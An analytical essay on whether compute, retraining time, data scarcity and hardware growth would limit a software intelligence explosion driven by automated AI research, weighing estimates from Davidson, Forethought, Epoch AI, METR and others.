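Davidson gives many reasons to expect compute to limit AI research less than the manufacturing estimates suggest. One is that those estimates often come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas full automation could raise AI labour by many orders of magnitude. The table supports this, since doubling labour raises research effort 1.33-fold if ρ is −1 and 1.41-fold if ρ is 0, a difference that messy economic data can hardly detect. This makes the manufacturing estimates weak evidence, but it doesn't show that ρ is close to 0 in AI research.

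Davidson turns to economic growth over long periods, which fits ρ = 0 well. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because a business can't make good use of a sudden influx of workers in the short run, but over time people invent methods that suit the new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work within days or weeks. However, economies accumulated capital as well as workers over the long run, so their growth doesn't show what happens when labour multiplies and capital stays fixed.

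Davidson also mentions an extreme case in which AI researchers replace compute with thought by doing an experiment's arithmetic in their heads. He accepts that this wouldn't be feasible. It also wouldn't help on a fixed cluster, because AI thought runs on chips and would use far more of them than running the experiment would.

A better argument is that factory studies measure the effect of adding workers, while AI researchers may also become smarter and faster. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much progress would speed up if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one rather than its median one. Their median guess was that progress would be six times as fast. If that is right, ρ can't be as low as −0.4 with equal weights, because the speedup would then stay below six even with unlimited, perfect researchers. But eight people's guesses about a hypothetical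 company are weak evidence. The gain also depends on AI having better judgement than today's staff, and poor judgement was the main weakness of the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested.

### Whether researchers can use smaller experiments

With more labour, a company could design each experiment more carefully, stop it as soon as the result was clear, and test ideas on smaller models. How far this would make up for limited compute depends partly on how much compute past discoveries needed.

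*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used to develop each one. Barnett found that researchers could have developed half of them with no more compute than training GPT-2 took, or with only eight H100 chips. He concludes that a cap on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

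This is the best evidence that useful research can require little compute, but there are three reasons not to rely on it too heavily. Among innovations that took significant resources, the compute needed doubled every year. A catalogue of successful innovations also leaves out the compute that researchers used on ideas that failed. And the half of the innovations that needed little compute may supply much less than half of the progress. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose value grows with scale.

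*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) attributes a large part of the improvement in language models to techniques that help even when compute is very scarce, such as FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out one of the Transformer's main calculations. Josephson is less optimistic about such techniques and attributes most of the improvement to innovations that need a lot of compute.

Together, these studies suggest that a company short of compute could keep finding improvements but might miss the most important ones. But they all describe what human researchers did when compute was growing quickly and there was little reason to use it sparingly.

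### Whether better algorithms make experiments cheaper

The argument that could most weaken the compute objection is that more efficient algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments as well as for AI researchers. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many of both on the same chips, provided that the models it trains in experiments stay at the same level of capability. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort whatever the value of σ, so the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is again *r* > 1.

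If experiments benefit less than AI researchers do, the condition falls in between. Suppose each 1% gain in efficiency lets the company run 1% more AI researchers but only 0.5% more experiments. If σ is below 1, the number of experiments eventually determines the pace of research, and the condition becomes *r* > 2.

Sceptics can reply that experiments at a fixed level of capability lose their value as frontier models improve. If a useful experiment needs, say, 1% of the compute of the company's largest possible training run, then better algorithms make both more capable but don't let the company run more experiments. Whitfill and Wu's second version assumes this.

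Davidson answers that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs have grown faster than the world's stock of AI chips. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it apparently didn't. At the growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 4–5x a year for training runs and 3.3x for the stock of chips, the number of possible near-frontier experiments would fall by between 18% and 34% a year.

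This makes a σ near zero hard to believe, but it doesn't exclude a milder bottleneck. The number of researchers rose quickly over the same period and could have made up for fewer large experiments if σ were, say, 0.7. Measured algorithmic progress also includes gains from using existing methods in larger models, so it might not reflect a slowdown in discovery.

### Whether some routes avoid the bottleneck

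The constant-elasticity function describes a process that is only as fast as its scarcest input. Davidson suggests that AI research may instead have several possible routes to progress, only one of which has to work. Researchers might extrapolate from small experiments, design much better ones, improve the scaffolding around existing models, or use AI to produce data that train the next AI. If any of them needs little compute, a company with abundant labour will take it.

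The routes do differ in how much compute they need, but several need more than they seem to. Generating training data means running models at length, and AI 2027 forecasts that the leading company will use 20% of its compute for this. Developers have to test new scaffolding by running a model on many tasks. Scaffolding might also give a quick gain and then no more, after which the company would have to return to the slower routes. The argument can save the case for self-sustaining acceleration only if at least one route both needs little compute and has room for many successive doublings of efficiency, and nobody has identified one that clearly meets both conditions.

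### Davidson's estimate

To choose a value of ρ, Davidson asks how fast AI software could improve today if trillions of superintelligent researchers suddenly joined the effort without any additional chips. After talking with AI researchers, he finds it implausible that progress would be less than 10 times as fast as it is now, and somewhat implausible that it would be less than 30 times as fast. With equal weights, a maximum speedup of about 30 times corresponds to ρ = −0.2, so he thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0.

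This is a judgement about a workforce that is hard to imagine, and he acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a lower cap. His range also depends on the equal weights. If compute has two-thirds of the weight, a cap of 30 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.12.

Davidson says that the choice of ρ within this range makes little difference until AI labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude, so compute is unlikely to block an intelligence explosion in its early stages. Judging by the table, the difference shows up sooner. With a thousand times as much labour, research effort rises 32-fold if ρ is 0 and 10-fold if ρ is −0.2. Both are very large speed-ups, so he is right that compute wouldn't prevent a dramatic start. But a threefold difference in pace matters to a forecaster, and compute begins even earlier to affect whether progress keeps accelerating.

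In the Forethought note, Davidson very tentatively puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%, an estimate he gave before Whitfill and Wu had published their estimates. He defines such an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in less than a year, without more hardware. That would be five years of software progress in one if algorithmic efficiency now grows 10x a year, or more than ten years of progress if it grows 3x a year. Sustaining a fivefold or tenfold average speed-up while ideas get harder to find would be impossible if research effort could only rise fourfold, but possible if it could rise 32-fold. The chance of a smaller acceleration must be higher than 10–40%.

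### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from theory and existing data, and experiments are now the best way to make progress. They propose giving randomly chosen researchers different compute budgets and comparing how much each group improves an algorithm. If researchers with few chips did nearly as well as those with many, limited compute would slow research only a little. Random assignment matters because companies normally give the most compute to the projects and people they think most promising, which makes compute look more useful than it is.

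They also propose scaling experiments, in which researchers test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. The results would bear on the disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two versions, because the number of frontier-sized experiments matters much less if results from small runs carry over reliably. A third set of experiments would measure how much software progress comes from better data, which statistical studies of published papers can't isolate.

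Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of both researchers and compute. This would be expensive, so they offer two cheaper alternatives. A company could run the experiment with AI labour in place of human labour, or it could ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with double the researchers, double the compute, or double both.

The survey could test extreme claims. If σ were near zero, managers should say that doubling the researchers alone would achieve almost nothing. But the survey couldn't distinguish a low cap from no cap. Doubling labour raises research effort about 1.33-fold when the cap is 2 and 1.41-fold when there is no cap, and managers can't judge a difference that small.

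An experiment with AI could vary the amount of labour much more. With 100 times as much labour and equal weights, research effort rises 3.3-fold if ρ is −0.5, 6-fold if it is −0.2 and 10-fold if it is 0. A careful trial might detect these differences. The main difficulty would be interpreting a poor result, since the extra AI researchers might achieve little because they lacked either chips or judgement. Giving some of the AI teams more compute as well would help separate the two explanations.

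Ho and Whitfill doubt that such experiments would settle the debate. Showing that an algorithm works at the frontier takes as much compute as a frontier training run, so few organisations could do the most informative tests. A reader of their article also questioned whether the experiments would add much to existing machine-learning research, and suggested studying what prevents AI from doing real AI development tasks. But even modest-scale trials would give forecasters their first estimate of σ from AI research that doesn't depend on guesses about how companies spent their money.

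## Adding the time to retrain models and gather data

Even a company with plenty of compute for experiments would have to wait to benefit from many of its discoveries. In the growth equation, every gain in algorithmic efficiency immediately increases research effort. But finding a better training method doesn't change a model that has already been trained. If researchers discover in March how to train a model with a tenth of the compute, the AIs doing the company's research in April are no smarter than before. They improve only once the company has trained a model with the new method, which may require new data.

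### How long training runs and release cycles last

There is little public data on training times after mid-2025. In Epoch AI's records, GPT-4 took 95 days to train, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra took 100 days, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 89 days and xAI's Grok 3 took 90 days. Grok 3 used about 17 times as much compute as GPT-4 in slightly less time, so the extra compute came from more and better chips. But GPT-3 took only about 15 days in 2020, and Epoch AI found that training time for frontier language models had grown about 1.4x a year since then.

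This growth can't continue for long, because a developer who waits can start with better algorithms and chips. Suppose algorithms and hardware together improve at a continuous rate *g* per year, and a company wants a model ready by a fixed date. A run that starts *s* years before that date gets *s* years of computing, but its algorithms and chips are only e^(−*gs*) times as effective as those available at the end. The product *s* × e^(−*gs*) is largest when *s* = 1/*g*. If algorithms improve 3x a year and hardware 1.35x, *g* is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4, and the longest sensible run is about 8.6 months. This matches Epoch AI's central estimate. If software progress became ten times as fast, the limit would fall to about a month, so companies would have a strong reason to shorten their runs as progress accelerated.

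Companies release models much more often than they train them from scratch. According to The Next Web's article *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5*, the company brought out GPT-5 and several successors without fully retraining its base model, the network that pretraining produces. GPT-5.5 came out about 14 months after GPT-4.5. Axios reported its release in *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026), about a month after the press first reported that pretraining had finished, so the stages after pretraining probably took at least several weeks.

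According to The Decoder's article *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the model with the highest ECI score changed 17 times after February 2024, and the median model held the lead for about seven weeks. The investor Tomasz Tunguz used a different index and found a median of about 3.5 months between large improvements. Because several companies compete for the lead, neither figure measures the length of one company's cycle.

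METR's study of Anthropic comes closer. It identified three unreleased models that finished training in July, August–September and September–October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic was finishing a model every month or two, but runs can overlap, so the dates don't show how long each one took. They also don't show whether any of the models started from scratch. Three months is still a reasonable assumption for a full run, but it is based mostly on models from 2025 and earlier.

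### Trading better models for shorter runs

Suppose a company's last training run took 100 days, and its researchers then make training ten times as efficient. On the same chips, the company can train for another 100 days and get a model with ten times the effective compute, train a model as capable as the last one in 10 days, or choose something in between. The table uses Cunningham and colleagues' conversion, in which 1% more effective compute adds 0.065 ECI points.

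| Length of new run | Effective compute, compared with the old model | Gain in ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 10x | 15 |
| 50 days | 5x | 10 |
| 32 days | 3.2x | 7.5 |
| 10 days | 1x | 0 |

Retraining need not stop acceleration, because a run about a third as long still delivers half of the possible gain in capability. If each generation of AI researchers makes training four times as efficient, the company can use one doubling to improve the next model and the other to halve the training run. If the first run takes 100 days, the next ones take 50, 25, 12.5 and so on. All the runs together take less than 200 days, and effective compute doubles with each one.

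However, runs might not shorten this easily. Training is a long series of updates to the network, each starting from the result of the one before. Halving the number of updates halves the length of the run, but halving the computation in each update does so only if the company can divide the update among its chips finely enough to finish it in half the time. If some minimum training time remained, it would eventually limit how fast AI could advance.

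### How much retraining delays an explosion

In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson uses the same trade-off to estimate the delay. He first ignores retraining and asks how many times software efficiency must double before the pace of software progress doubles. His very rough answer is five, though he thinks it could be as low as two or above ten. In the growth equation with λ = 1, this number is *r*/(*r* − 1), so five doublings correspond to an *r* of 1.25.

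He then splits each cycle of progress into improving the software and retraining the AI. To double the overall pace, the company must do both in half the time. Five doublings of efficiency make the research twice as fast, and the company uses a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model in half the time. The pace therefore doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

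Retraining adds one doubling of efficiency to the number needed for the pace of progress to double. The addition is the same however fast progress would otherwise accelerate, so it matters most in extreme scenarios. If the pace would have doubled after one doubling of efficiency, for example, retraining raises that to two. Davidson assumes that research stops during training, which overstates the length of a cycle. Researchers keep working during a run, although much of what they discover after it begins has to wait for the next one.

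Davidson also built a spreadsheet model that starts when AI fully automates AI research. Efficiency then doubles about once a month, which he considers about ten times today's pace. Monthly doubling is about four to eight times as fast as the estimates of 3x to 10x a year.

In the version without retraining, every new algorithm immediately makes the AI researchers more productive. In the version with retraining, the company spends half of its compute on research and half on continuously training the AI. The AI's productivity rises in proportion to all the effective compute used to train it, including an initial run of 100 days. Better algorithms make little difference at first because the initial run makes up most of that total. After 60 days, training compute is four times as effective as it was at the start, but total effective compute has risen only 1.6-fold.

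The table gives the time until capability becomes infinite, an end point Davidson uses only for convenience. The values of *r* again assume λ = 1.

| Doublings of efficiency before the pace doubles | *r* | Without retraining | 30-day first run | 100-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 1.5 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 2 | 2 | 3 months | Not given | 10 months |
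| 1.5 | 3 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

If the first training run takes 100 days, retraining makes the explosion about three times as long, and Davidson expects it to last more than 10 months unless the parameters are very extreme. If the first run takes 30 days, retraining makes the explosion about twice as long, and it usually lasts more than 7 months.

These delays are much larger than 20% because the spreadsheet starts with a long training run even though software progress is already very fast. In the theoretical analysis, companies automate research gradually and shorten their runs as they do. By the time software progress is ten times as fast, runs are short and delay the next model much less. The spreadsheet better describes a sudden, unexpected jump to full automation, since the company would have had no reason to shorten its last run.

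The calculation of the longest sensible run supports the gradual version if companies see the acceleration coming. When efficiency doubles every month, 1/*g* is about 44 days. A 44-day run would use about 1.6 times as much effective compute as a 100-day run that finished on the same day, because it would start eight weeks later with better algorithms. A company already progressing this fast would therefore be unlikely to choose a 100-day run.

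The spreadsheet's delay is still twofold with a 30-day run. Part of this may come from giving only half of the compute to research, which could double the time by itself. But Davidson writes that both versions would take 35 days to double software with the initial amount of AI labour, so it isn't clear how much the split contributes. He warns that the note is rough, and it is also inconsistent about effective training compute, which rises 13-fold in 200 days in the table but 100-fold in the text.

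The spreadsheet might also understate the delay, because it lets the company add new training to an old model, while some algorithms would require training a new model from scratch. A delay of between 20% and threefold is a sensible allowance, with the higher end applying if automation arrives suddenly.

### Ways to improve AI without starting again

Davidson's estimates leave out gains from post-training and from running models more efficiently. He thinks these gains could allow a very fast takeoff without retraining from scratch. OpenAI's 14-month gap between full retrains suggests that companies already rely heavily on them.

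Reinforcement learning can greatly improve an existing base model. After OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best ECI score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning, according to Epoch AI. Reinforcement learning probably doesn't account for all of the difference, since companies improved other things at the same time. But the difference would be hard to explain if important gains always required a new base model.

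Some of that boost may be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 post about METR's updated estimates, predicts slower progress once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share of training compute. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of training compute, a company can give it ten times as much by adding 9% to the total. If it uses half, the same increase requires 5.5 times as much compute overall. The post predicted that the slowdown would come in 2026 or 2027, but METR found that Anthropic was still progressing unusually fast in October 2026.

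Reinforcement learning also seems to help more in some settings than in others. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems that gives models few attempts and no outside tools. A company's AI researchers would normally have tools and many attempts, so this is weak evidence against an acceleration of AI research. However, reinforcement learning alone can't deliver the gains from a better pretraining method, because the company has to train a new base model to get them.

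Developers can also continue training the existing network with newer methods and data. If the new method is ten times as efficient, ten more days of training add as much as the original 100-day run did, instead of 10%. This works well for a better choice of data or a better rule for updating the network, but not for a radically different network design. A company that moved from the LSTM to the Transformer couldn't simply copy the old network's weights into the new one, although it could use the old model's output as training data.

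Better tools around a fixed model take effect soonest. Code that runs a model twice as fast gives the company twice as many AI researchers that day, and a better way of dividing up their work might also help immediately. But neither change improves a model's research judgement much, and there is a limit to how much of a chip's capacity software can use.

How much these methods reduce the delay depends on how much they contribute to *r*. Suppose all software improvements together give an *r* of 1.5, but those that work without a new base model give only 0.8. Progress would slow during each long training run and jump when the new model arrived. If the improvements that need no new base model alone gave an *r* above 1, progress could keep accelerating during the run. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much of *r* comes from each kind of improvement.

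### Why data may set the pace

Reinforcement learning needs environments, each consisting of a task, a simulated or real place to do it, and a way to score the result. Environments stop being useful as models improve. If every attempt at a task succeeds, or every attempt fails, the scores don't distinguish good methods from bad ones. Someone therefore has to make harder tasks for each generation of models.

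AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year over the past two years, according to *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, published by the AI news site Transformer in July 2026. This is still small compared with the tens of billions they spend on compute. But companies also produce data themselves, which by some guesses uses about 20% of their compute.

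More money may not help quickly where experts are scarce. Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, builds training environments for several leading AI companies. Some of these environments train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material a model reads. McIntyre told Transformer that designing these tasks requires top security testers, who are in limited supply. Recordings of experts doing their ordinary jobs are easier to collect but probably too unstructured for current training methods.

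Feedback can also take a long time. Tests can check a program within minutes, but it may take weeks to find out whether a research plan is good. Running a thousand plans at once produces more results, but doesn't produce the first result any sooner. If training requires ten two-week rounds of plans, each based on the results of the last, it takes 20 weeks however many chips the company has.

Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher, thinks AI research includes many skills that are hard to learn from existing data, such as designing experiments and coordinating dozens of projects. Much of the relevant knowledge is in people's heads, or depends on studies that nobody has done. For example, he told Transformer that even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, the recordings would take months, the first attempt to use them would fail, and researchers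 would need more time to learn how. He expects these delays to lengthen the takeoff by several years.

The TSMC example matters less for a software intelligence explosion, because AI that improves software on a fixed stock of chips doesn't have to learn how to manufacture them. Reed's argument is more convincing for research judgement, since there may be few suitable records for AI to learn it from.

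### Whether a shortage of data would stop acceleration

Forethought takes the opposite view in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026). It agrees that a lack of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research, especially if skills from reinforcement learning keep transferring poorly to new tasks. But it doubts that a lack of data would stop progress from accelerating once the research is automated. With better software, developers can reach the same capability using less compute and less data, and researchers can use the same data in many experiments, so the amount of data doesn't have to grow with the pace of research.

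The company would also be well placed to collect data on AI research, since the research happens on its own computers. When an AI failed at a research task, other AIs could study the failure, write better examples and design new environments.

Forethought identifies two problems that would still slow progress. One is a "paradigm tax" on new methods. Today's models learned about the Transformer from a huge number of tutorials, discussions and programs. If AI invents a replacement, there will be no such material about it, and a few AI-written papers won't be enough for models that need many examples to learn. AI could fall below human level at research because it had made its own training material out of date. The company would then have to generate many examples of the new method or find a way to train models with fewer.

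The other problem is that better data becomes harder to produce once AI surpasses human level. Companies can currently pay experts for demonstrations, as OpenAI reportedly did when it hired former investment bankers to build financial models. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to produce better examples itself, perhaps by thinking for much longer or by setting problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. Forethought would be surprised if these two problems more than doubled the length of an explosion.

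It argues that data problems make each stage harder by roughly the same proportion, so stages that would have become shorter still do. This holds only if the delay shrinks in proportion to the rest of the stage. Suppose successive doublings of efficiency would otherwise take 100, 80, 64 and 51 days. If data problems add 50% to each, they take 150, 120, 96 and 77 days, and progress still accelerates. If each doubling instead needs 60 extra days of data collection, they take 160, 140, 124 and 111 days. Later doublings get closer to 60 days but never take less, so growth approaches a steady rate, which would still be about 68-fold a year.

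As AI improves, it should take less time to generate and check data on the company's computers, but getting data from human experts or slow experiments might take just as long every time. Reed and Forethought therefore disagree largely about whether AI research can keep improving with only the data that AI can generate and check this way.

Estimates of *r* may also be too high because they include past gains from human data. Forethought thinks better data may explain a large part of the measured gains in algorithmic efficiency. If AI can keep making such gains with, say, 50% more work each time, *r* doesn't change. If it can't replace them, *r* falls. For example, losing a third of past efficiency growth would lower an *r* of 1.4 to about 0.9, so progress would slow. Forethought notes that data in many fields has already been approaching the level of the best experts, and finds it plausible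 that software progress in those fields hasn't slowed. If so, the effect is probably small, but that wouldn't show how easily data can improve beyond expert level.

METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of a data bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. METR's staff had seen Anthropic's internal figures on data efficiency, so its finding is better evidence than most outside arguments. However, METR wasn't confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation. The public can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

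AI that excelled at AI research would still need data to learn other jobs. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects it to need enormous numbers of expert examples in every field. Forethought expects AI to have discovered much more efficient ways to learn by then. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, which shows that such efficient learning is possible. Forethought also points out that a learning method can transfer even when a trained network doesn't. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the method behind DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero worked for both games.

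If AI could learn as efficiently as people do, recording 1,000 workers in each job for four months would provide over 300 years of experience per job. Companies might refuse to share their data, but Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. That would require methods developed mainly on digital tasks to work in physical jobs too, which the sceptics in Transformer's article doubt. The time AI takes to learn these jobs affects forecasts of how soon it will transform the wider economy, but not estimates of the speed of AI research alone.

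## Adding hardware growth and comparing the two routes to acceleration

Holding the stock of chips fixed shows what software could do alone, but AI could also increase the supply of chips. More computing power would raise capability directly and relax the limits on experiments, AI researchers and training runs. Progress could therefore keep accelerating even if software feedback alone couldn't sustain the acceleration. Acceleration from hardware would start more slowly, though, because factories and power plants take much longer to build than models take to train.

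### How AI could increase the supply of compute

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two hardware loops. In the chip-technology loop, AI takes over research at companies such as Nvidia (which designs AI chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which makes chipmaking machines). In the chip-production loop, AI and robots also build and run the factories, and mine and transport the raw materials. In a third, financial loop, more capable AI brings in revenue that companies spend on chips.

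Factories can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that they would need about a year to print as many chips as already exist. Better manufacturing methods take longer, because ASML has to build new machines and factories have to install them.

Still, a better design would spread faster than in most industries. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so chips installed that year supplied two-thirds of the total by year's end. If all factories had switched to a design twice as powerful in January 2026, then at recent growth rates the total stock a year later would have been about 1.6 times as large as without the new design. AI might cut chip design time from months to days, but that would remove little of the year spent printing the chips.

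Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate chip research later than AI research. Chip experts often pass on their knowledge through apprenticeship, and they don't work at AI companies, so there is less data to train on. The work is also more varied, and many of its experiments are physical. However, the returns to hardware research have historically been about 5, higher than most estimates for software. AI would supply only the thinking, so its returns would be lower, but Davidson and colleagues still expect them to exceed 1.

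The production loop has the longest delays. A new chip factory takes years to build, and power stations and grid connections can take years too. Data centres are quicker. Companies now take the largest ones from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

If robots could build everything needed to make more robots and chips, twice as many robots would build twice as much, and output would grow at a steady percentage rate. If the robots also improved their own design, growth would accelerate, unless raw materials became scarce faster than technology could compensate. But the steady rate might at first be slower than today's growth. If robots and factories needed two years to build a second set of themselves, output would double every two years, whereas sales of AI computing power now double every nine months. Today's growth depends partly on moving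 money and manufacturing capacity into AI from elsewhere, which can't continue indefinitely.

The investment loop is already running. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a yearly rate of 8-fold in early 2026. A company with more revenue can rent existing chips almost immediately, but this leaves fewer for other companies and doesn't increase the industry's total. The price of renting AI chips normally falls by about 30% a year, but Todd reports that it rose by 30% over four months in early 2026. Some of the extra money was therefore raising the price of existing chips, and it will increase the total supply only as factories expand.

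The table gives Davidson and colleagues' very rough estimates for the software loop and the two hardware loops.

| Loop | What AI has to take over | Main delay | Chance that it sustains acceleration by itself | Possible gain in effective compute before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | About three months to train a new model | 50% | About a trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | Research at chip companies | Months to change factories, then about a year of printing | 65% | About a million-fold |
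| Chip production | All the labour of building and running chip factories | Years to build factories | 80% | About 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

They put the chance of acceleration at 75% for software and chip technology together, and at 90% when chip production is included. These figures leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles. Chip technology has better odds than software because hardware research has had higher returns, and chip production has the best odds because robots could build more robots. A forecaster who accepts these odds should be more confident that AI progress will accelerate eventually than that it will do so soon after full automation.

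### When the loops together sustain acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues extend their condition for self-sustaining acceleration to include money. AI companies accumulate algorithms, chips and data, and each of these helps them acquire more of the others. Growth accelerates by itself if a 1% rise in all of them, in the right proportions, makes them accumulate more than 1% faster. This happens when three terms add up to more than 1:

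- **The software loop.** Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms.
- **The indirect economic loop.** More capable AI earns more money, which buys training compute and data, which make AI more capable. This loop needs no new algorithms.
- **The direct economic loop.** More capable AI earns more money, which buys chips for experiments and AI researchers, which find better algorithms.

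Because the terms are added together, their total can exceed 1 even if the software loop is too weak by itself. If AI had no effect on revenue, the last two terms would be zero, leaving the original condition.

A simplified version shows how large the effect on revenue has to be. Suppose we leave out data and assume that better algorithms and more training compute raise capability equally. The condition becomes

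*s* + *v* + (*v* × *r* × *c*) > 1.

Here *s* is the strength of the software loop, *v* is the percentage by which revenue rises when effective compute rises by 1%, *r* is the returns to research, and *c* is compute's share of research spending. These examples assume that *r* is 1 and, because companies don't publish *c*, that it lies between 1/3 and 2/3. If the software loop is 1.8 times too weak to sustain acceleration, as in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, *s* is about 0.56, and *v* has to exceed 0.33 if *c* is 1/3 or 0.27 if *c* is 2/3. If the loop is five times too weak, *s* is 0.2, and *v* has to exceed 0.60 if *c* is 1/3 or 0.48 if *c* is 2/3.

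Cunningham and colleagues haven't estimated the condition yet, but their data allow a crude check. They cite revenue growth of about 3x a year for AI companies. If effective compute grows 15x a year and causes all of that growth, *v* is ln 3 / ln 15, or about 0.41. For either value of *c*, this value meets the condition if the software loop is 1.8 times too weak, but not if it is five times too weak.

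It is probably an overestimate, because revenue would have grown even without better models as more customers adopted the existing ones. The condition also assumes that the number of chips added rises in proportion to revenue, which would not hold for the industry if chip prices rose. For the whole economy, *v* must be far lower at present. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over three years.

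AI companies currently get most of their budgets from investors rather than customers. Their spending can therefore rise before revenue does if investors expect AI to improve, and collapse if investors change their minds.

The condition also doesn't show when acceleration would begin. Two economies could both score 1.2, but if one takes a year to turn revenue into working chips and the other takes five, the second will accelerate much later. Cunningham and colleagues left the economic loops out of their main calculation partly because they expect the larger ones to be slow.

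Some tasks in AI and chip research may stay hard to automate. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that an intelligence explosion could in principle happen anyway if AI automated the remaining tasks in both fields quickly enough. They add that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard.

### How fast compute is growing

The usual figure for growth in the world's AI computing capacity is 3.3x a year. It comes from a trend that Epoch AI fitted to quarterly chip sales since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*). That period includes 2023, when companies rushed to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT and the capacity added each quarter grew about 6x a year. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that quarterly additions had grown only about 2.5x a year since 2024.

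There are some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant. They may also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July.

If yearly additions keep growing 2.5x, the total stock, which tripled in 2025, will grow about 2.7x in 2026 and 2.6x in 2027. A forecast that starts now should therefore use a figure closer to 2.5x than to 3.3x unless it assumes that AI will speed up chip production. For scale, Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the stock was equivalent to more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips (*Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*).

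The number of AI researchers could grow faster than these figures imply. Running an AI agent depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips, both of which have improved. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists an estimate that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Training experiments may not have benefited as much, in which case newer hardware adds more AI labour than experiment compute.

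The leading AI companies' computing power has also grown faster than the world's stock of chips. OpenAI's grew about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025. A company can do this for a while by taking a larger share of the total. If it starts with 10% of the world's AI compute and grows 4x a year while the total grows 2.5x, it will need all of the world's AI compute after about five years, and from then on it can grow only as fast as the total.

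### Power, memory and money

The power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024 (about 2.3x a year). Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity doubled every seven months (about 3.3x a year). Computing capacity per watt has therefore improved by only about 1.4x a year, and most of the growth at record sites has required more electricity.

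The world's AI chips already draw tens of gigawatts of power, comparable to New York state's demand. Local opposition to data centres is also growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that it led American developers to cancel at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026, and that projects worth $85 billion had been cancelled in three years.

Memory is another potential limit. It has grown to nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. This means that expanding processor factories wouldn't be enough if memory factories didn't keep up, though a high cost share doesn't prove there is a shortage. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

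Money has been easier to find so far. Capital spending by the largest data centre owners has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch AI projected that capital spending at five of them (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) would exceed the cash their businesses generated in the third quarter of 2026, so they would have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings. However, after studying Anthropic's plans, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute.

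Over a longer period, the size of the economy becomes the limit. Investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of American GDP in early 2026, twice its earlier share. Suppose the computing power added each year keeps growing 2.5x, while each dollar buys 1.35 times as much as the year before. Spending then has to grow about 1.85x a year. If GDP stays roughly constant, investment would reach about 9% of GDP after three years and 30% after five. So the present pace probably can't last far into the 2030s unless AI, through the hardware loops, makes chips much cheaper or the economy much larger.

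### How a compute slowdown would delay new capabilities

Whitfill and colleagues estimate what would happen to AI time horizons if compute growth slowed and no software feedback loop took over. In their model, compute contributes through both training and experiments, and algorithmic progress depends only on the experiments. If compute grows half as fast, so do both contributions and, after a short adjustment, the time horizon.

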